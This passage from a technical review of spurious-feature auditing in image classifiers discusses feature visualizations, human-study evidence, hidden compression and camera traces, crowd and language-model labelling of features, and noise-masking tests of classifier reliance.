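A similarity of 1 means that the network processes the optimized image like another photograph of the class, and 0 means that it processes the image like a photograph of something else. The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where an optimized image of a cat was no closer to photographs of cats than photographs of airplanes or pizzas were. It rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

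The network processes optimized images differently from photographs well into its middle layers, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimized images do not explain how it processes photographs. A difference only in the earliest layers would be harmless, because a good picture can have unnatural colours or textures.

Ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain why optimized images take an unusual path through the network. The researchers tested this with ImageNet-V2, which contains newer photographs of ImageNet's classes, and NINCO, which contains only objects outside those classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class were much more similar to each other than optimized images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

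The result covers only class units, in one network and with one way of optimizing images, whereas an audit mostly concerns features inside the network. Passing the check would also prove little. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. If the unit's optimized image shows a realistic cow on grass, the network will process it like a natural image and it will pass the check, but the auditor may still conclude that the unit detects cows.

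### What the extremes of a feature can establish

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can infer from such pictures. They assume that a user knows which images give a unit its lowest and highest activations, knows both values, and must predict the unit's activation for any other image. Guessing the midpoint between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. No rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule and any unit, there is another unit with the same two images and values on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range for some image.

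An invented example illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose a series of images changes gradually from plain gray to a bird feeder, and two units both have an activation of 0 for the gray image and 10 for the feeder. The first unit stays at 0 until the halfway image and then climbs, while the second reaches 10 by the halfway image and stays there. Using the same prediction for both units at the halfway image would therefore be off by at least 5 for one of them.

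Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network, or that its activation is a piecewise linear function of the image, does not help. A second theorem shows that the user cannot even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees require much stronger assumptions, such as the activation changing slowly enough from one image to another.

These worst-case results show that the pictures need support from other evidence, but not that pictures of units in trained networks usually mislead people. How often they do is an open question. Geirhos and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. Across 84 units of Inception-V1, people tended to score higher on units whose optimization path started out straighter, with a correlation of −0.36 between the bend at the start of the path and the human score. Straightness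 measured over the whole path showed no such relation.

### How far the criticism reaches current audits

Researchers who look for spurious features can reply that they rely heavily on top-activating photographs and that they optimize images on adversarially robust networks. Neuhaus and colleagues also make only small changes to the image.

The photographs avoid the path objection, because they are natural images and the network processes them as such, but the other objections still apply. Geirhos and colleagues note that a silent unit with a less negative constant would also change which photographs rank highest. Their theorem extends to top photographs, since two units can share the same top five and still respond differently to every other image. Photographs also make it hardest to tell whether a unit responds to the cow or the grass, because the two appear together. An image optimized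 from plain gray has an advantage here because it can show one without the other, as when the feeder appeared without a hummingbird.

Visualizations of adversarially robust networks can also be made misleading. Geirhos and colleagues found that the classifier they had trained to recognize optimized images for Inception-V1 still did so with 99.19% accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They had to adjust the silent units, because optimized images exceeded the range of activations for natural images by less than in an ordinary network, and some units responded more strongly to a photograph than to an optimized image. After the adjustment the method worked, and the network's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.8%.

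For a network that nobody has tampered with, the smaller gap is reassuring because the optimized image shows the feature closer to its normal range of activation. A small budget should help for the same reason. An auditor can check this by comparing the optimized image's activation with the highest activation among photographs. If the optimized image's activation is several times higher, the image is weak evidence of what the feature does on photographs. Robust training also tends to make activations change more slowly. The theorem allows guarantees when they change slowly enough, but robust training does not ensure that they do.

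Geirhos and colleagues ran the path check only on Inception-V1, so we don't know whether images from a robust network would pass. An auditor can run the check on a feature inside the network by using the feature's own top photographs as the reference class and random photographs as the other classes. The auditor would compare the layers before the feature, especially the middle ones.

### What people learn from the pictures

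Other research tests whether the pictures help people predict a feature's behaviour. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit of Inception-V1 and nine that activate it least. Participants then had to choose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, activates it strongly.

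In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimized images and 92% with photographs, and they answered almost four seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, the scores were 72% with optimized images and 91% with photographs. These fell to 64% and 73% when participants saw just one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. Experts did no better than lay people.

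This does not contradict the theorem, because people can do well on one network's units with no guarantee that they will do well on the next network's. The test was also designed to be easy, since the two photographs came from opposite extremes. An audit usually requires a finer distinction, such as whether a unit responds to a hummingbird's plumage or to the feeder beside it. If one photograph shows a hummingbird at a feeder and the other a truck, participants will choose the same photograph whichever they believe, so a score of 92% doesn't mean that they identified the right attribute. In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested causal understanding and, as Geirhos and colleagues report, found no evidence that optimized images improve it more than simpler pictures do.

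*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can partly solve the matching task without understanding the feature. The experiment replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. Participants should then have scored 50%, but 62 people scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials on a ResNet-50, and 46 people scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials on a vision transformer. They could still use the weakly activating images to work out what the feature was not about, rule out one photograph and choose the other.

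This advantage differs between networks, so it can reverse a comparison. An earlier study put the ResNet-50 ahead of the transformer, 83% to 80%. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer is ahead, at 27 points above its baseline compared with 23 for the ResNet-50. The criticism matters less for the finding that photographs help more than optimized images, which also held when participants saw no weakly activating images.

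Colin and colleagues replaced the matching task with two others. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers, two trained on labelled images and four foundation models, which are trained on very large datasets for general use. Participants saw an optimized image of a latent, nine of the photographs that activated it most, and heatmaps of where it was active. Some then clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new photograph, and others described the latent in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

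| Model | Clicking score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, base size | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People understood the latents of all four foundation models less well than those of the supervised model of the same size. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score and the lowest agreement, so an auditor's confidence in a name is poor evidence that the name is right. Latents active in a compact region were easier to understand, and compactness had a correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score, though across only six models. Everyone saw all three kinds of picture, so the study cannot show which kind helped.

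Clicking is the more useful test for an audit because someone who expects plumage will click in a different place from someone who expects a feeder. But Colin and colleagues left out latents that were active on more than 10% of all patches, so we can learn little from their scores about patterns that spread over whole images.

### Signals that no picture shows

Some signals have neither a location nor a visible appearance. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They altered the compression, sharpening or size of ImageNet photographs, often too subtly for a person to notice, and trained a linear classifier to identify the alteration from the encoder's output. With the best encoders trained on images with captions, as CLIP is, the classifier was over 80% accurate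 for each type of alteration, compared with 17% by guessing for compression and 33% for the other two.

The output also contains traces of the camera. The researchers masked 95% of each image to exclude clues from the photograph's subject. The classifier still named the camera's manufacturer correctly in more than 20% of cases for every encoder trained with captions, and in over 30% for some, compared with 11% for guessing.

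Such traces can distort judgements about content. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. They then used each encoder to match an original photograph to the other photograph of the same subject by similarity. One encoder found almost every match when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the match, but fewer than 85% when they came from the same type as the original photograph.

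Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, investigated whether classifiers learn to use these traces as evidence for a class. In ImageNet, compression settings are weakly associated with the classes, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. In ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, the association is 0.067, and networks trained on that collection were more sensitive to compression. To test the cause directly, the researchers assigned one of 22 compression settings to each class and varied the share of training images compressed with their class's setting. Once the association was strong, a ResNet-50 learned to use compression as a shortcut, becoming less accurate on the original test images but more accurate on test images with the same link between class and compression.

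The effect is probably small in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Stojnić and colleagues could read the compression setting from the middle blocks of a normally trained ResNet-50, but less well from the deeper blocks, which suggests that the network mostly discards this information. In the network trained with a strong association, the signal kept getting clearer with depth.

Demographic cues can be just as hard to see. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, trained classifiers on data in which a person's sex was closely tied to the label. One task was to recognize hair colour in portraits and another to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. For each task they compared three networks: the audited one, a baseline trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict sex. They divided the heatmaps into regions and ranked the regions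 by their importance to each network. From the rankings of the audited network and the sex predictor they then removed whatever the baseline's ranking could explain, and correlated the remainders $e$:

$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(e_{\mathrm{audited}},\, e_{\mathrm{sex}}\big).$$

A high value means the audited network differs from the baseline by giving weight to the regions that reveal sex. With ResNet-50, the value was about 0.96 for portraits and 0.9 for X-rays. As the researchers made the training data more balanced, the value for portraits became negative, while the value for X-rays moved towards zero. They interpret this as a sign that the cue is in particular parts of a face but spread across an X-ray, though this interpretation is tentative. The method needs labels for the suspected attribute and aligned images, so it suits scans and portraits better than ImageNet.

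The same experiments show that a network can contain a signal without relying on it. A simple classifier could predict sex from the penultimate layer almost equally well whether the network's training data were skewed or balanced. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the scores were 0.982 and 0.972 for portraits, and 0.924 and 0.909 for X-rays. Yet the networks trained on balanced data were much more accurate on the group they handled worst. Similarly, finding camera traces in encoders does not show that the traces affect matching and classification, so the tests of those effects are needed to interpret the finding.

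A latent that responds to image compression would have top photographs with nothing visible in common and a map covering most of the image, so an auditor could easily dismiss it as meaningless. If such a feature contributes a lot to a class, it is worth comparing the camera, file format and compression of its high-activation and low-activation images or, for scans, the patients' age, sex and hospital. To test directly for compression, the auditor can save the same images at several compression settings and measure the feature again, which takes a few minutes.

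### Checks to run

A description of a feature should predict the feature's activation on images the auditor has not yet seen. It is best to write the description down first, for example "responds to feeders, with or without a bird", and then test it on photographs that were not used to name the feature. If the class has enough images, the auditor can use half to name the feature and half to test the description.

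The test photographs should cover the whole range of activations, including zero. Zhou and colleagues show that for a rare feature, most images above a fixed threshold lie only just above it, so a small change in the threshold can change many of the images selected. Sampling a few images from each part of the range avoids relying on a single threshold. It can also reveal that a feature is highly active on feeders but moderately active on red flowers, in which case describing it as a feeder feature is accurate only for high activations.

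Next, someone who has not seen the activations should use the description to predict which of two photographs activates the feature more. Many of the pairs should be similar overall but differ in the suspected attribute, such as two hummingbirds of which only one is at a feeder. With 40 pairs, a person who guesses will get 27 or more right only about 2% of the time. A second person should judge the same pairs using the description of an unrelated feature, because Colin and colleagues found that the real baseline can be higher than 50%. If the feature has a location, both people can also click where they expect it to be active.

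A description can pass all of these checks and still be wrong if two attributes, such as the cow and the grass, always occur together in the test photographs. The auditor then has to find or take photographs that show each attribute alone and measure the feature's activation on them.

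## Deciding whether a feature belongs to the object

Once an auditor knows that a feature responds to feeders, someone has to decide whether a feeder is part of a hummingbird. That case is easy, but the answer is less obvious for ImageNet classes such as "lumbermill" and "matchstick", and a full audit requires thousands of these judgements. Crowd workers, machine-learning researchers and, more recently, language models have made them.

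### Five crowd workers per feature

Singla and Feizi recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each task covered one neuron and one class and had two panels. The left panel showed the neuron's top five images for the class, each with its heatmap and feature attack. The right panel gave the class's names, a broader category, a dictionary definition, Wikipedia links and three photographs from ImageNet's validation set.

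The main question asked what the red region of the heatmaps focused on. Workers had three possible answers, each with examples:

- part of the main object, such as a cat's whiskers or a lobster's legs
- some other object, such as the baby in a bassinet or the graffiti on a freight car
- the background, such as the water behind an albatross

Workers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and gave written reasons. Singla and Feizi rejected short, generic reasons and paid a bonus for detailed ones. They admitted only workers who had completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of 95% or more.

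Five workers judged each pair of class and neuron. Singla and Feizi labelled the feature spurious for that class if at least three workers chose "other object" or "background", and core otherwise. For example, two votes for "background" and one for "other object" made the feature spurious even if the other two workers chose "main object".

The pay was ten cents per task, or about $8 an hour, which implies 45 seconds per judgement. Singla and colleagues later used the same procedure for the rest of ImageNet. At ten cents each, the 25,000 judgements for all 5,000 pairs would have cost about $2,500, excluding bonuses and fees.

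In the first study, workers judged 160 pairs to be spurious, and these came from 93 of the 232 classes. Singla and Feizi had picked the classes on which two networks were most and least accurate, so the sample was not random. But the share of spurious pairs was similar in the other 768 classes, at 12% (468 of 3,840) compared with 14% in the first study. The 15 classes with five spurious neurons include "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

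Workers can judge only the features that the ranking selects. The instructions used graffiti on a freight car as an example of a separate object, but neither study reported a spurious feature for "freight car". Neuhaus and colleagues later found the graffiti among their principal components.

### One researcher and a second check

In the study by Neuhaus and colleagues, a machine-learning researcher examined ten components for each of the 1,000 classes. For each component, the screen showed the image optimized from plain gray, the five training images with the largest contributions, and a heatmap for each of the six. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if it met all three of these criteria:

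- The optimized image mainly shows an object that does not belong to the class.
- The five training images consistently show that same object.
- The heatmaps lie mainly off the class object.

The first person spent about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and marked 337 components as spurious. A second person then checked those 337 and removed any on which the two disagreed, leaving 322 in 233 classes. Because the second person checked only components already marked as spurious, this step could remove components marked by mistake but could not find any the first person had missed.

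### Why the counts differ

| | Singla and colleagues | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for | Any spurious feature | Harmful spurious features |
| Candidates per class | 5 neurons | 10 principal components |
| Judges | 5 crowd workers | 1 researcher, then a second for those marked spurious |
| Rule | At least 3 of 5 votes | All three criteria met, and both people agree |
| Spurious | 630 of 5,000 (12.6%) | 322 of 10,000 (3.2%) |
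| Classes affected | 357 | 233 |

The stricter rule probably explains most of the gap, though the studies also used different robust networks. The crowd workers count a feature that responds to water behind a duck as spurious if the heatmap lies on the water. Neuhaus and colleagues also require an optimized image that mainly shows the water, which is evidence that water alone might trigger the class.

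The crowd study's total of 630 also counts some patterns more than once, because it counts class-neuron pairs. For "badger", three of the five neurons had the same five top images. For "groom", four neurons had very similar images and heatmaps, and workers labelled three of them spurious and one core. The number of distinct spurious patterns must therefore be smaller than 630.

Three of the four "groom" neurons were also labeled by a vote of 3 to 2, and a vote that close is unreliable. If 60% of all workers would call a feature spurious, a random panel of five would still label it core 32% of the time, and four identical features would get a mixture of labels 77% of the time.

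Requiring two people to agree does not seem to prevent such inconsistencies, although Neuhaus and colleagues argue that it does. Two independent judges would both call this feature spurious with probability $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so two identical features would get different labels 46% of the time, compared with 43% for the panel of five. Requiring agreement does make a "spurious" label more trustworthy, because a doubtful feature usually ends up as "not spurious". For an audit, it is better to keep the vote counts, treat a 3 to 2 result as undecided, and judge features with nearly the same top images once, as a group.

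### Letting a language model judge

Crowd workers can tell a bird from a feeder, but few could say whether a bright line on a chest X-ray is part of a disease. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to make this kind of judgement for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube clearly visible on X-rays, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) found signs of this in a network trained on medical images and text. Among X-rays without pneumothorax, simple classifiers attached to the network's later layers gave the disease a higher probability when a drain was present.

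Fel, Kowal and colleagues built a training set of 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did, so the drain alone identified the diagnosis. They trained a top-k autoencoder with 12,288 latents on the output of RAD-DINO, a network for X-rays, and kept the 120 latents that best separated the two groups of patients. For each latent, they gave the language model the five X-rays that activated it most, with the active regions marked, but no drain labels and no information about which diagnosis the latent was associated with. The model described the marked structure in a phrase and scored it from 0 to 10.

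The researchers compared two prompts for a language model. In the first, they told it that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a drain, and asked how specifically the latent marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. In the second, they asked only whether the marked structure was a spurious cue, meaning something that is not evidence of pneumothorax but might go along with it in a particular dataset. With the first prompt, 24 latents scored 8 or more as tube latents. With the second, 38 scored 8 or more as spurious, including 18 of the 24 tube latents and others that respond to ECG electrodes, writing on the image and the image border. The second prompt never mentioned drains, but it did list medical devices, image borders and text as possible cues, so the language model had some guidance on what kinds of thing to look for.

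#### How well the scores found the drain

No one had labelled the individual latents, so Fel, Kowal and colleagues tested the selected latents as a group. They ranked 600 X-rays by how strongly these latents were active. Within each diagnosis, they paired the top 40% with the bottom 40%, as if the first had drains and the second did not. The average difference between the activation vectors in a pair gives one direction, and they added the seven directions along which the differences varied most. They then checked whether these eight directions, the columns of $\hat V$, contain the direction $v$ obtained from actual drain labels:

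$$\|\hat V^{\top} v\|_2 = 0.982 \ \text{(tube prompt)}, \qquad 0.983 \ \text{(generic prompt)} .$$

A value of 1 means that $v$ lies within the span of the eight directions. Eight random directions in this 768-dimensional space would give about $\sqrt{8/768} \approx 0.10$, but that baseline is too low. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which the span of any eight directions derived from real X-rays is likely to include. A span built from randomly chosen latents would be a fairer baseline. The result is good evidence that the selected latents capture the drain, but it doesn't measure the error rate of the individual scores.

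The drain labels are imperfect too. The X-rays come from the CheXpert collection, which has no drain labels, so the researchers used labels that an automatic detector had produced for an earlier study. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained another detector for the same collection. On a test set of 60 images, its area under the curve was 0.84, meaning it ranked an X-ray with a drain above one without a drain 84% of the time. Random labelling errors would not change the average direction much, but they would affect judgments about single images more.

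#### What acting on the scores achieved

Fel, Kowal and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on RAD-DINO's output, with a penalty on how much its score depended on the selected directions. They tested it on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain status, and reported accuracy on the worst of the four groups. This accuracy was 33.3% without the penalty and 56.0% with training data balanced between drains and no drains. Several versions of the penalty based on the language model's choices matched or exceeded 56.0%, even though their training data contained no patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax, or a pneumothorax but no drain.

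The improvement over 33.3% is substantial, but even 56% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. With 25 patients in a group, each patient accounts for 4 percentage points, so small differences from the balanced classifier mean little.

The method was also not fully automatic, because the researchers used drain labels to balance the 600 X-rays that the latents ranked and to choose settings such as the number of directions. An auditor who doesn't yet know about the shortcut has no such labels, but can still use the language model's scores to sort latents for human inspection, which requires neither step.

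*LINE* (2026), a method in which a language model describes neurons over repeated rounds, compared its descriptions with Singla and Feizi's features for six ImageNet classes. Three of the classes had heavily spurious features and three relied mainly on core ones, and classes this clear-cut are an easy test. Before relying on a language model's scores, an auditor should have people label about 100 of the same features without seeing the scores. The sample should include features the model scored low, because otherwise the comparison can't show which features the model wrongly scored low.

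### A label applies to a feature and a class together

One neuron in the robust network seems to respond to mountains. Crowd workers labelled it core for the ImageNet classes that name mountains, valleys and volcanoes, and spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot". Singla and colleagues show that its heatmaps and feature attacks look alike in all six classes. The neuron detects the same thing each time, but that thing belongs to the object in only some of the classes. Labelling each of the 2,048 neurons once and reusing the label for every class would therefore be a mistake.

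A neuron can also get different labels because it is polysemantic. An auditor can tell the two situations apart by comparing the top images for the two classes. Both labels can be right if the images show the same pattern, but if the patterns differ, the neuron needs a separate description for each class.

If a feature has a single meaning, an auditor can describe it once and compare that description with each class that uses the feature. This saves work when there are many classes, because it takes a while to establish that a feature responds to snowy peaks, but only seconds to decide whether a snowy peak is part of a ski.

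### Disputed cases

Some classes, such as "lakeside" and "geyser", name a scene. The crowd workers' three answers are suited to an object in front of a background and don't fit these two classes, yet workers labelled at least one neuron spurious for each. For scene classes, the auditor should replace the question about the main object with a written list of what the scene must contain, such as water and a shore for "lakeside".

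Other classes name places with few distinctive visible features. Neuhaus and colleagues found components for "lumbermill" that respond to tree trunks and planks. They call these clearly spurious because they see nothing in the images specific to a lumber mill. Someone else might answer that a working mill nearly always has logs in it. They also treat the shopfront as spurious for "bookshop". A shopfront is part of most bookshops, so a crowd worker could reasonably have chosen "main object". But other shops have one too, and a classifier that labels them all "bookshop" is making a mistake. For "bookshop", an auditor should therefore record both whether the feature is part of the object and whether it is enough to identify it.

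An object may also be too small to see. In ImageNet's "puck" photographs, ice hockey players and the edge of the rink fill most of the picture, and the puck is tiny or missing. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the networks never learned the puck. Judges can therefore label every feature correctly and still find no core feature. Choosing better features would not help, because the problem is in the photographs. A similar problem may explain why all five neurons were labelled spurious for both "space bar" and "seatbelt".

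Context can also help a classifier get the right answer. Singla and colleagues show a photograph of a matchstick that is mostly outside the frame, which the network recognizes by the flame. The flame is spurious by their definition, since an unlit match has none, but it is good evidence of a match. In another photograph, the network labels a fireboat "airship" because of what seems to be a cloudy sky.

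To see which effect is more common, Singla and colleagues studied the 324 classes that had both core and spurious neurons. For each class, they compared images that the robust network wrongly assigned to it with images of the class that the network classified correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had higher average activations on the spurious neurons and lower ones on the core neurons, which is consistent with the spurious features causing the errors. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, so the spurious activations favoured the correct classification and the core activations did not. The other 223 classes showed neither pattern. These averages don't prove what caused any single error, but they suggest that spurious features cause errors in this network more often than they prevent them. Removing every spurious feature without checking the class would still be rash, because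 in some classes these features seem to help.

### A fact about the object or a choice about the classifier

Whether a feature is "always part of the object" is nearly a matter of fact in clear cases, such as a feeder and a hummingbird. Disputed cases are harder because the word "object" doesn't specify what to include, so whoever writes the instructions has to decide. Singla and Feizi gave workers examples in which legs are not part of a maillot and a baby is not part of a bassinet. These decisions are sensible, but they were made before anyone voted, so agreement among the workers partly reflects the instructions.

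Whether a classifier *should* use a feature is a separate question that can't be settled from the images. Fel, Kowal and colleagues demonstrate this by training classifiers to follow different human-chosen rules on the same photographs. For "church", they trained one classifier to rely on the building and another to rely on the trees around it. Covering the building lowered the first classifier's "church" score by about 31%, and covering the trees lowered the second's by about 71%. Covering the other region barely affected either score. For a breed of dog, they trained a classifier to rely on the tongue when it is visible and otherwise on the ears. Both are parts of the dog, so labelling them "core" would not have determined which one the classifier should use.

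The intended use can therefore change whether a classifier should use a feature, even when nobody disputes the feature's description. For example, a chest drain is not part of the lung. A hospital that wants to find untreated collapsed lungs has to prevent its classifier from using drains, but a researcher searching an archive for patients who have already received treatment might want the classifier to use them.

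Writing the choice down before judging any features makes it explicit. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) starts from a human-written specification for each class and uses a vision-language model to compare it with explanations of the classifier's individual predictions. To save computation, it checks the training images on which the classifier is most certain, assuming that shortcuts are easier to learn than core features and so produce more confident predictions.

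"Part of the object" is still the best default for a general classifier such as one trained on ImageNet, because people can apply it without knowing how the classifier will be used. An auditor with a particular use in mind should record two answers for each feature and class: whether the feature responds to part of the object, and whether the classifier may rely on the feature. For the flame feature and the matchstick class, the first answer is no. The second could be yes for a classifier that sorts holiday photographs and no for one that has to find unlit matches in luggage.

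## Adding noise to the masked region and measuring the drop

To measure how much a classifier relies on water to recognize a drake (a male duck), Singla and Feizi add noise to the region that the water feature marks and count how many of the photographs the classifier still gets right. Crowd workers' labels can't measure this, because they only record whether the workers consider water part of the drake. The masks marking these regions come from Singla and Feizi's robust network, but the test works on any classifier that predicts the same classes.

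### Choosing the images and checking the masks

For class $i$ and feature $j$, Singla and Feizi take the roughly 1,300 ImageNet training images labelled $i$ and keep the 65 that activate the feature most, a set they call $\mathcal{D}(i,j)$. They use the feature's activation map for each image as the soft mask $m$.

Crowd workers had labelled each feature after seeing only five images, so its heatmaps might highlight something else in the rest of its image set. The researchers therefore showed five workers the five most and five least activating images from each set, with heatmaps, and asked whether the heatmaps focused on the same attribute in both groups. Most workers said yes for 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%). The check did not cover core features.

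Singla and colleagues later checked all 5,000 pairs of class and feature on a wider set, the 260 most activating images. Workers compared 15 images from each set, including the five with the lowest activations. The maps passed for 96.5% of core pairs (4,216 of 4,370) but only 86.8% of spurious pairs (547 of 630). One likely reason is that some classes have too few images with the spurious attribute. About 15% of the hummingbird training images, or 195, show a whole feeder, so a set of 260 would have to include images that show only part of one. This is less of a problem in the noise test, which uses only the top 65 images. An auditor with a smaller dataset can compare the most and least activating images in the set in the same way, and shrink the set until both show the same attribute.

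### Adding the noise

The noisy image is

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Each entry of $z$ is an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the mask scales the noise at each pixel. Singla and Feizi set $\sigma$ to 0.25. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 64 brightness levels out of 255 where the mask is 1, half that where the mask is 0.5, and zero where the mask is 0. The region looks grainy, but a person can still see what it contains, so Singla and Feizi expected a good classifier to keep its prediction.

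They considered filling the region with black instead. But ordinary ImageNet classifiers aren't trained on images with black patches, so a drop in accuracy might come from the unfamiliar patch rather than the missing water. The masks are also rough outlines. If a mask for water covers part of the duck, filling it with black removes that part of the duck, whereas noise leaves it recognizable. Noise is also closer to what appears in ordinary photographs, since camera sensors produce some, though rarely this much.

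The drop is the accuracy on the 65 images before adding noise minus the accuracy after adding it. Each image accounts for about 1.5 percentage points, so a 3-point difference between two features is a difference of two images.

### The drake result

An ordinary ResNet-50 recognizes 95.4% of ImageNet's drake training images. Singla and Feizi added noise to the masked region for each of the class's five features in turn. In the table, noise size is the average length of the change to the image.

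| Neuron | Crowd workers' label | Drop at σ = 0.25 (points) | Size of the noise | Drop with stronger noise (points) | Size of the stronger noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 736 | core | 0.0 | 28.9 | 7.7 | 55.6 |
| 1113 | core | 1.5 | 36.6 | 16.9 | 60.4 |
| 1339 | core | 4.6 | 32.9 | 16.9 | 54.7 |
| 925 | spurious | 41.5 | 47.5 | | |
| 341 | spurious | 46.2 | 55.2 | | |

Adding noise to either spurious region lowered the classifier's accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, or 27 of the 65 images. Adding noise to a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points, or three images. For this class, the classifier seems to depend more on the surroundings than on the duck.

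The spurious masks cover more of the image and so add more noise, which makes the comparison slightly uneven. To correct for this, Singla and Feizi raised $\sigma$ for the core features until the noise was about as large as for the spurious ones. The drops for core features grew to as much as 16.9 points, still less than half the smallest drop for a spurious feature.

They report similar trends for other classes after this correction, but their figures are mixed. For "ostrich", the spurious feature still caused the larger drop, 20.0 points against 6.2 for the core feature. For "house finch", the core feature's drop rose from 3.1 to 60.0 points, above the spurious feature's 24.6. The order also reversed for two other birds, "coucal" (41.5 for core, 27.7 for spurious) and "jacamar" (38.5 and 21.5). The corrected comparison is also biased, because the same amount of noise destroys more detail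 in a smaller region. An auditor should make both comparisons and trust results that hold in both, as the drake's does.

This matters for the study's headline figure, that 34 of the 93 classes with at least one spurious feature had one whose drop was at least 20 points larger than that of some core feature. The count uses uncorrected noise and includes house finch, coucal and jacamar. A class also counts if it has just one such pair of features, even if the classifier depends heavily on another core feature. The classifier therefore probably relies more on the surroundings than on the object in fewer than 34 classes.

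The same feature can matter a great deal for one class and hardly at all for another. Neuron 925 is spurious for "drake", "hippopotamus" and "American coot", a water bird. Adding noise to its region caused a drop of 41.5 points for the drake, 27.7 for the hippopotamus and 3.1 for the coot.

Classifiers differ just as much. Singla and colleagues added noise to spurious regions and tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B7, and two vision transformers. The transformers were ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet's labels, and a zero-shot CLIP model, which was not trained on them. The table gives accuracy before and after adding the noise for four of their examples.

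| Class | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B7 | ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-toed sloth | 97% → 32% | 94% → 69% | 88% → 83% | 68% → 0% |
| Mountain tent | 97% → 49% | 95% → 85% | 97% → 77% | 88% → 12% |
| Bee | 91% → 51% | 89% → 74% | 89% → 86% | 95% → 58% |
| Police van | 89% → 45% | 88% → 71% | 78% → 65% | 72% → 69% |

A spurious feature found in the robust network is therefore only a candidate until someone tests it on the classifier being audited. ViT-B/32 lost less accuracy than ResNet-50 in all four cases. It may depend less on these regions, or it may tolerate noise better anywhere in the image. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring the drop with noise on the object as well.

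### Core and spurious accuracy

Singla and Feizi's first summary measure combines all the features of a class. Let $\mathcal{S}(i)$ be the spurious features of class $i$, and $\mathcal{DS}(i)$ the union of their image sets. If an image belongs to several of these sets, it has several masks, and the combined mask $s$ takes the highest value at each pixel:

$$s_{p,q} = \max_{j} \; m^{(j)}_{p,q} .$$

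The core accuracy of a classifier $h$ on class $i$ is its accuracy with noise in the spurious regions:

$$\mathrm{acc}^{(C)}(i) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{DS}(i)|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{DS}(i)} \mathbb{1}\big[\,h(x + \sigma(z \odot s)) = i\,\big].$$

The "core" in core accuracy refers to the region that the noise leaves intact. Spurious accuracy is measured on the images that have core masks, with noise added to the core regions. A classifier that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

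Singla and Feizi measured both on ResNet-50, a wider ResNet and two EfficientNets, all ordinary convolutional networks. At every noise level, accuracy fell by about the same amount whether the noise was in the core or the spurious regions. They concluded that the networks do not distinguish between the two.

Singla and colleagues found several faults in this measure a year later. The two accuracies come from different images and even different classes, since 985 classes have a core feature but only 357 have a spurious one. The crowd workers' check had also shown that the spurious masks are less reliable. And the masks overlap, so noise meant for the background often covers part of the object too.

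Their repair uses only images with at least one core mask and defines everything else in relation to it. They combine an image's core masks into one mask $c$, again by taking the highest value at each pixel. Because $c$ often misses part of the object, they then enlarge it by dilation, which replaces each value with the highest value in a 5 by 5 square around it:

$$[\mathrm{dil}(c)]_{p,q} = \max_{-2 \le u,v \le 2} c_{p+u,\,q+v} .$$

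They repeat this 15 times, which spreads each value by 30 pixels in every direction in an image 224 pixels wide. With $\tilde c$ for the dilated mask, the two noisy images are

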